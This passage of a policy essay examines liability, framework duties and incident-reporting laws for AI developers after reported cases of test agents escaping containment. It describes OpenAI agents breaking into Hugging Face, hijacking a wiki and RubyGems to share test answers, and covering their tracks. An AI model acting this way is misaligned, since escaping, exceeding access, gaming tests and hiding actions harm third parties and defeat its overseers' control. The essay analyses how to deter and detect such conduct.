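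All of these depend on somebody suing. Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face partnered with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Civil liability will deter much less if the most likely victims of AI agents are companies that need to stay on good terms with the agents' developers.

### Holding a developer to its own promises

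California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027, as The Paypers reports in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

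The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework. Those who don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws could provide a workable standard for organisational fault. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to suspend any test in which AI agents escape their isolated environment, until a named safety officer approves a restart. If agents escape and the on-call staff let the test continue, a regulator can compare the promise with what happened. It doesn't need to find out which employee knew what, or prove what a reasonable company would have done.

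The duty to write a framework also requires managers to think about safety. P&O's directors had never considered what orders were needed to keep their ships safe, and directors who must publish such orders can hardly avoid considering it. The Bank of New England had adequate written rules on reporting cash, but one branch ignored them, which would itself be a violation under a law like SB 53.

Judging a company by its own promises gives it a reason to promise little. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but it mostly leaves the content to the developer. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains any important change.

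Many American courts let jurors treat a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof. New York's highest court excludes such rules when they demand more than reasonable care (*Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera*, 2005), because otherwise a company could avoid liability by setting itself lower standards. A prosecutor using Slabe's offence would want to rely on the framework to show which precautions were reasonable. It may work best as a minimum, so that a company would have to explain why it broke its own promise, but could still be at fault for keeping a promise that was too weak.

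### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been one. The laws share a definition with four categories, three of which require actual harm. That harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the intrusion caused nothing of that kind.

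The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It has further conditions:

- The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking and not deception, so the intrusion arguably met this condition.
- The incident must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest part to satisfy, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

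They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Slabe, writing after the outside investigation, says the agents tried to cover their tracks, so deception would now be easier to show. The last condition would still be a serious obstacle.

The framework duties have a similar limit. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so internal testing is not wholly exempt. But a developer could follow its framework and still let its agents break into several companies, if none of the break-ins threatened a catastrophe. In the EU, the duties begin when a model goes on the market. That timing may matter less in practice, since The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that OpenAI used the EU's reporting requirement for an incident involving a German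 wiki.

That incident shows why voluntary disclosure isn't enough. OpenAI's agents hijacked the wiki and the RubyGems platform in May to share test answers. According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed each incident only after outside researchers found it, and probably had no legal duty to disclose either.

On 9 October the Trump administration's new AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Such a statement can put pressure on companies, but it doesn't specify which incidents count or what a report must contain.

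Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, or that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, before anyone is hurt. The requirement would also cover models that the public can't use, because these tend to be more capable and may run with fewer safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

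### Whether new liability would stop companies looking

In Arlen's model of corporate crime, a company looks less hard for wrongdoing if what it finds can be used against it. AI developers are already in this position. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had not noticed. Under strict liability, a search like that could lead to claims for damages that nobody would otherwise have made.

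This problem is worse for rules that depend on what a company knows. The news site Forkast describes proposed legislation that would make companies criminally and civilly liable for failing to address known loopholes in their systems. A company that never looks for loopholes would have no known ones to address. The table compares how such a rule and two of the other proposals would apply if an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers.

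| | Developer never checked its logs | Developer found an earlier escape and fixed the cause | Developer found an earlier escape and ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for known loopholes | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Strict civil liability | Pays, if anyone traces the harm to it | Pays, and its logs may help the victim | Pays, and its logs may help the victim |
| Slabe's offence | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |

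Slabe's offence handles this problem best because a developer that never checked its logs can hardly prove due diligence. The Hawley–Murphy rule for developers also avoids the worst outcome, since "had reason to know" covers a developer that chose not to find out. But even under Slabe's offence, a company that discovers a harm nobody has traced to it can avoid a trial by keeping quiet.

The law could reward companies for disclosing incidents. American pilots who unintentionally break a flying rule can usually escape the penalty by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA, unless there was an accident or a crime. For AI developers, the law could reduce the fine if a company reports an incident before anyone else has connected it to the company, and raise the fine if the company conceals it. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July intrusion five days after Hugging Face announced the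 intrusion, but apparently before anyone outside had identified OpenAI as the source. It should probably get some credit for that disclosure, but none for the May incidents that outsiders uncovered.

The law could also restrict how others use a report. Victims of a plane crash can't use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that governments can learn from incidents without punishing the developers who look for them. That seems right for near misses, but when there is a victim, anonymity would protect the developer and disadvantage the victim.

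Credit works only if the company looks for problems, so the law also needs to set a minimum standard for looking. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and nothing specifies how thorough the assessment must be, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. A duty to keep complete logs and check them would remove much of the advantage a company gains from not knowing.

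Outsiders can also help with the checking. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). At the Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposed giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout a model's development. These researchers would be more likely than an annual auditor to notice agents misbehaving during a test. But a company that chooses and pays its inspectors has some influence over what they conclude, even when they are called independent, as Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen was, so it would be safer for a regulator to assign them.

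### Judging precautions in a young industry

Slabe writes that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about" under his offence. I think this is too optimistic for now. Eastland notes that there are few precedents on how careful companies must be when developing AI tools. That uncertainty would lead to convictions if the company had the burden of proof. If prosecutors had it, the uncertainty would let careless companies go free, much as it helped P&O.

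American courts have long held that a company can be liable even if it did no worse than the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry them. The appeal court still held the owners liable because radios were cheap and reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices. A court could similarly hold an AI developer liable for leaving out of its tests a monitor it already uses in its products, even if other developers did the same.

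This is harder to justify in a criminal case, where people should be able to know in advance what the law requires. Published frameworks help, because a company can't claim it didn't know its own rules. The commitment that several AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September may also help. Trump called it only "morally binding", but it describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement, according to Roll Call. A company that signed it would struggle to argue later that nobody in the industry thought such controls were necessary.

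Weil's supporters would point out that under strict liability, a court would need to decide only whether the system caused the harm. Somebody would still have to work out which precautions are worth paying for. Insurers might do this by charging careful developers less, but insurers have as little experience of AI accidents as judges do.

Slabe hopes that prosecutions would expose companies' safeguards to public scrutiny, which could gradually establish a standard. But he also expects convictions to be rare, and British experience suggests that large companies would usually settle before a jury heard the evidence. It would be better for a government to set out the basic precautions first. The UK published guidance on preventing fraud in November 2024, about ten months before its new offence came into force. A government that adopted Slabe's offence could do the same, starting with the precautions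 that mattered in July, which were monitoring agents during tests, stopping a test if they escape, and finding out why they escaped before restarting it.
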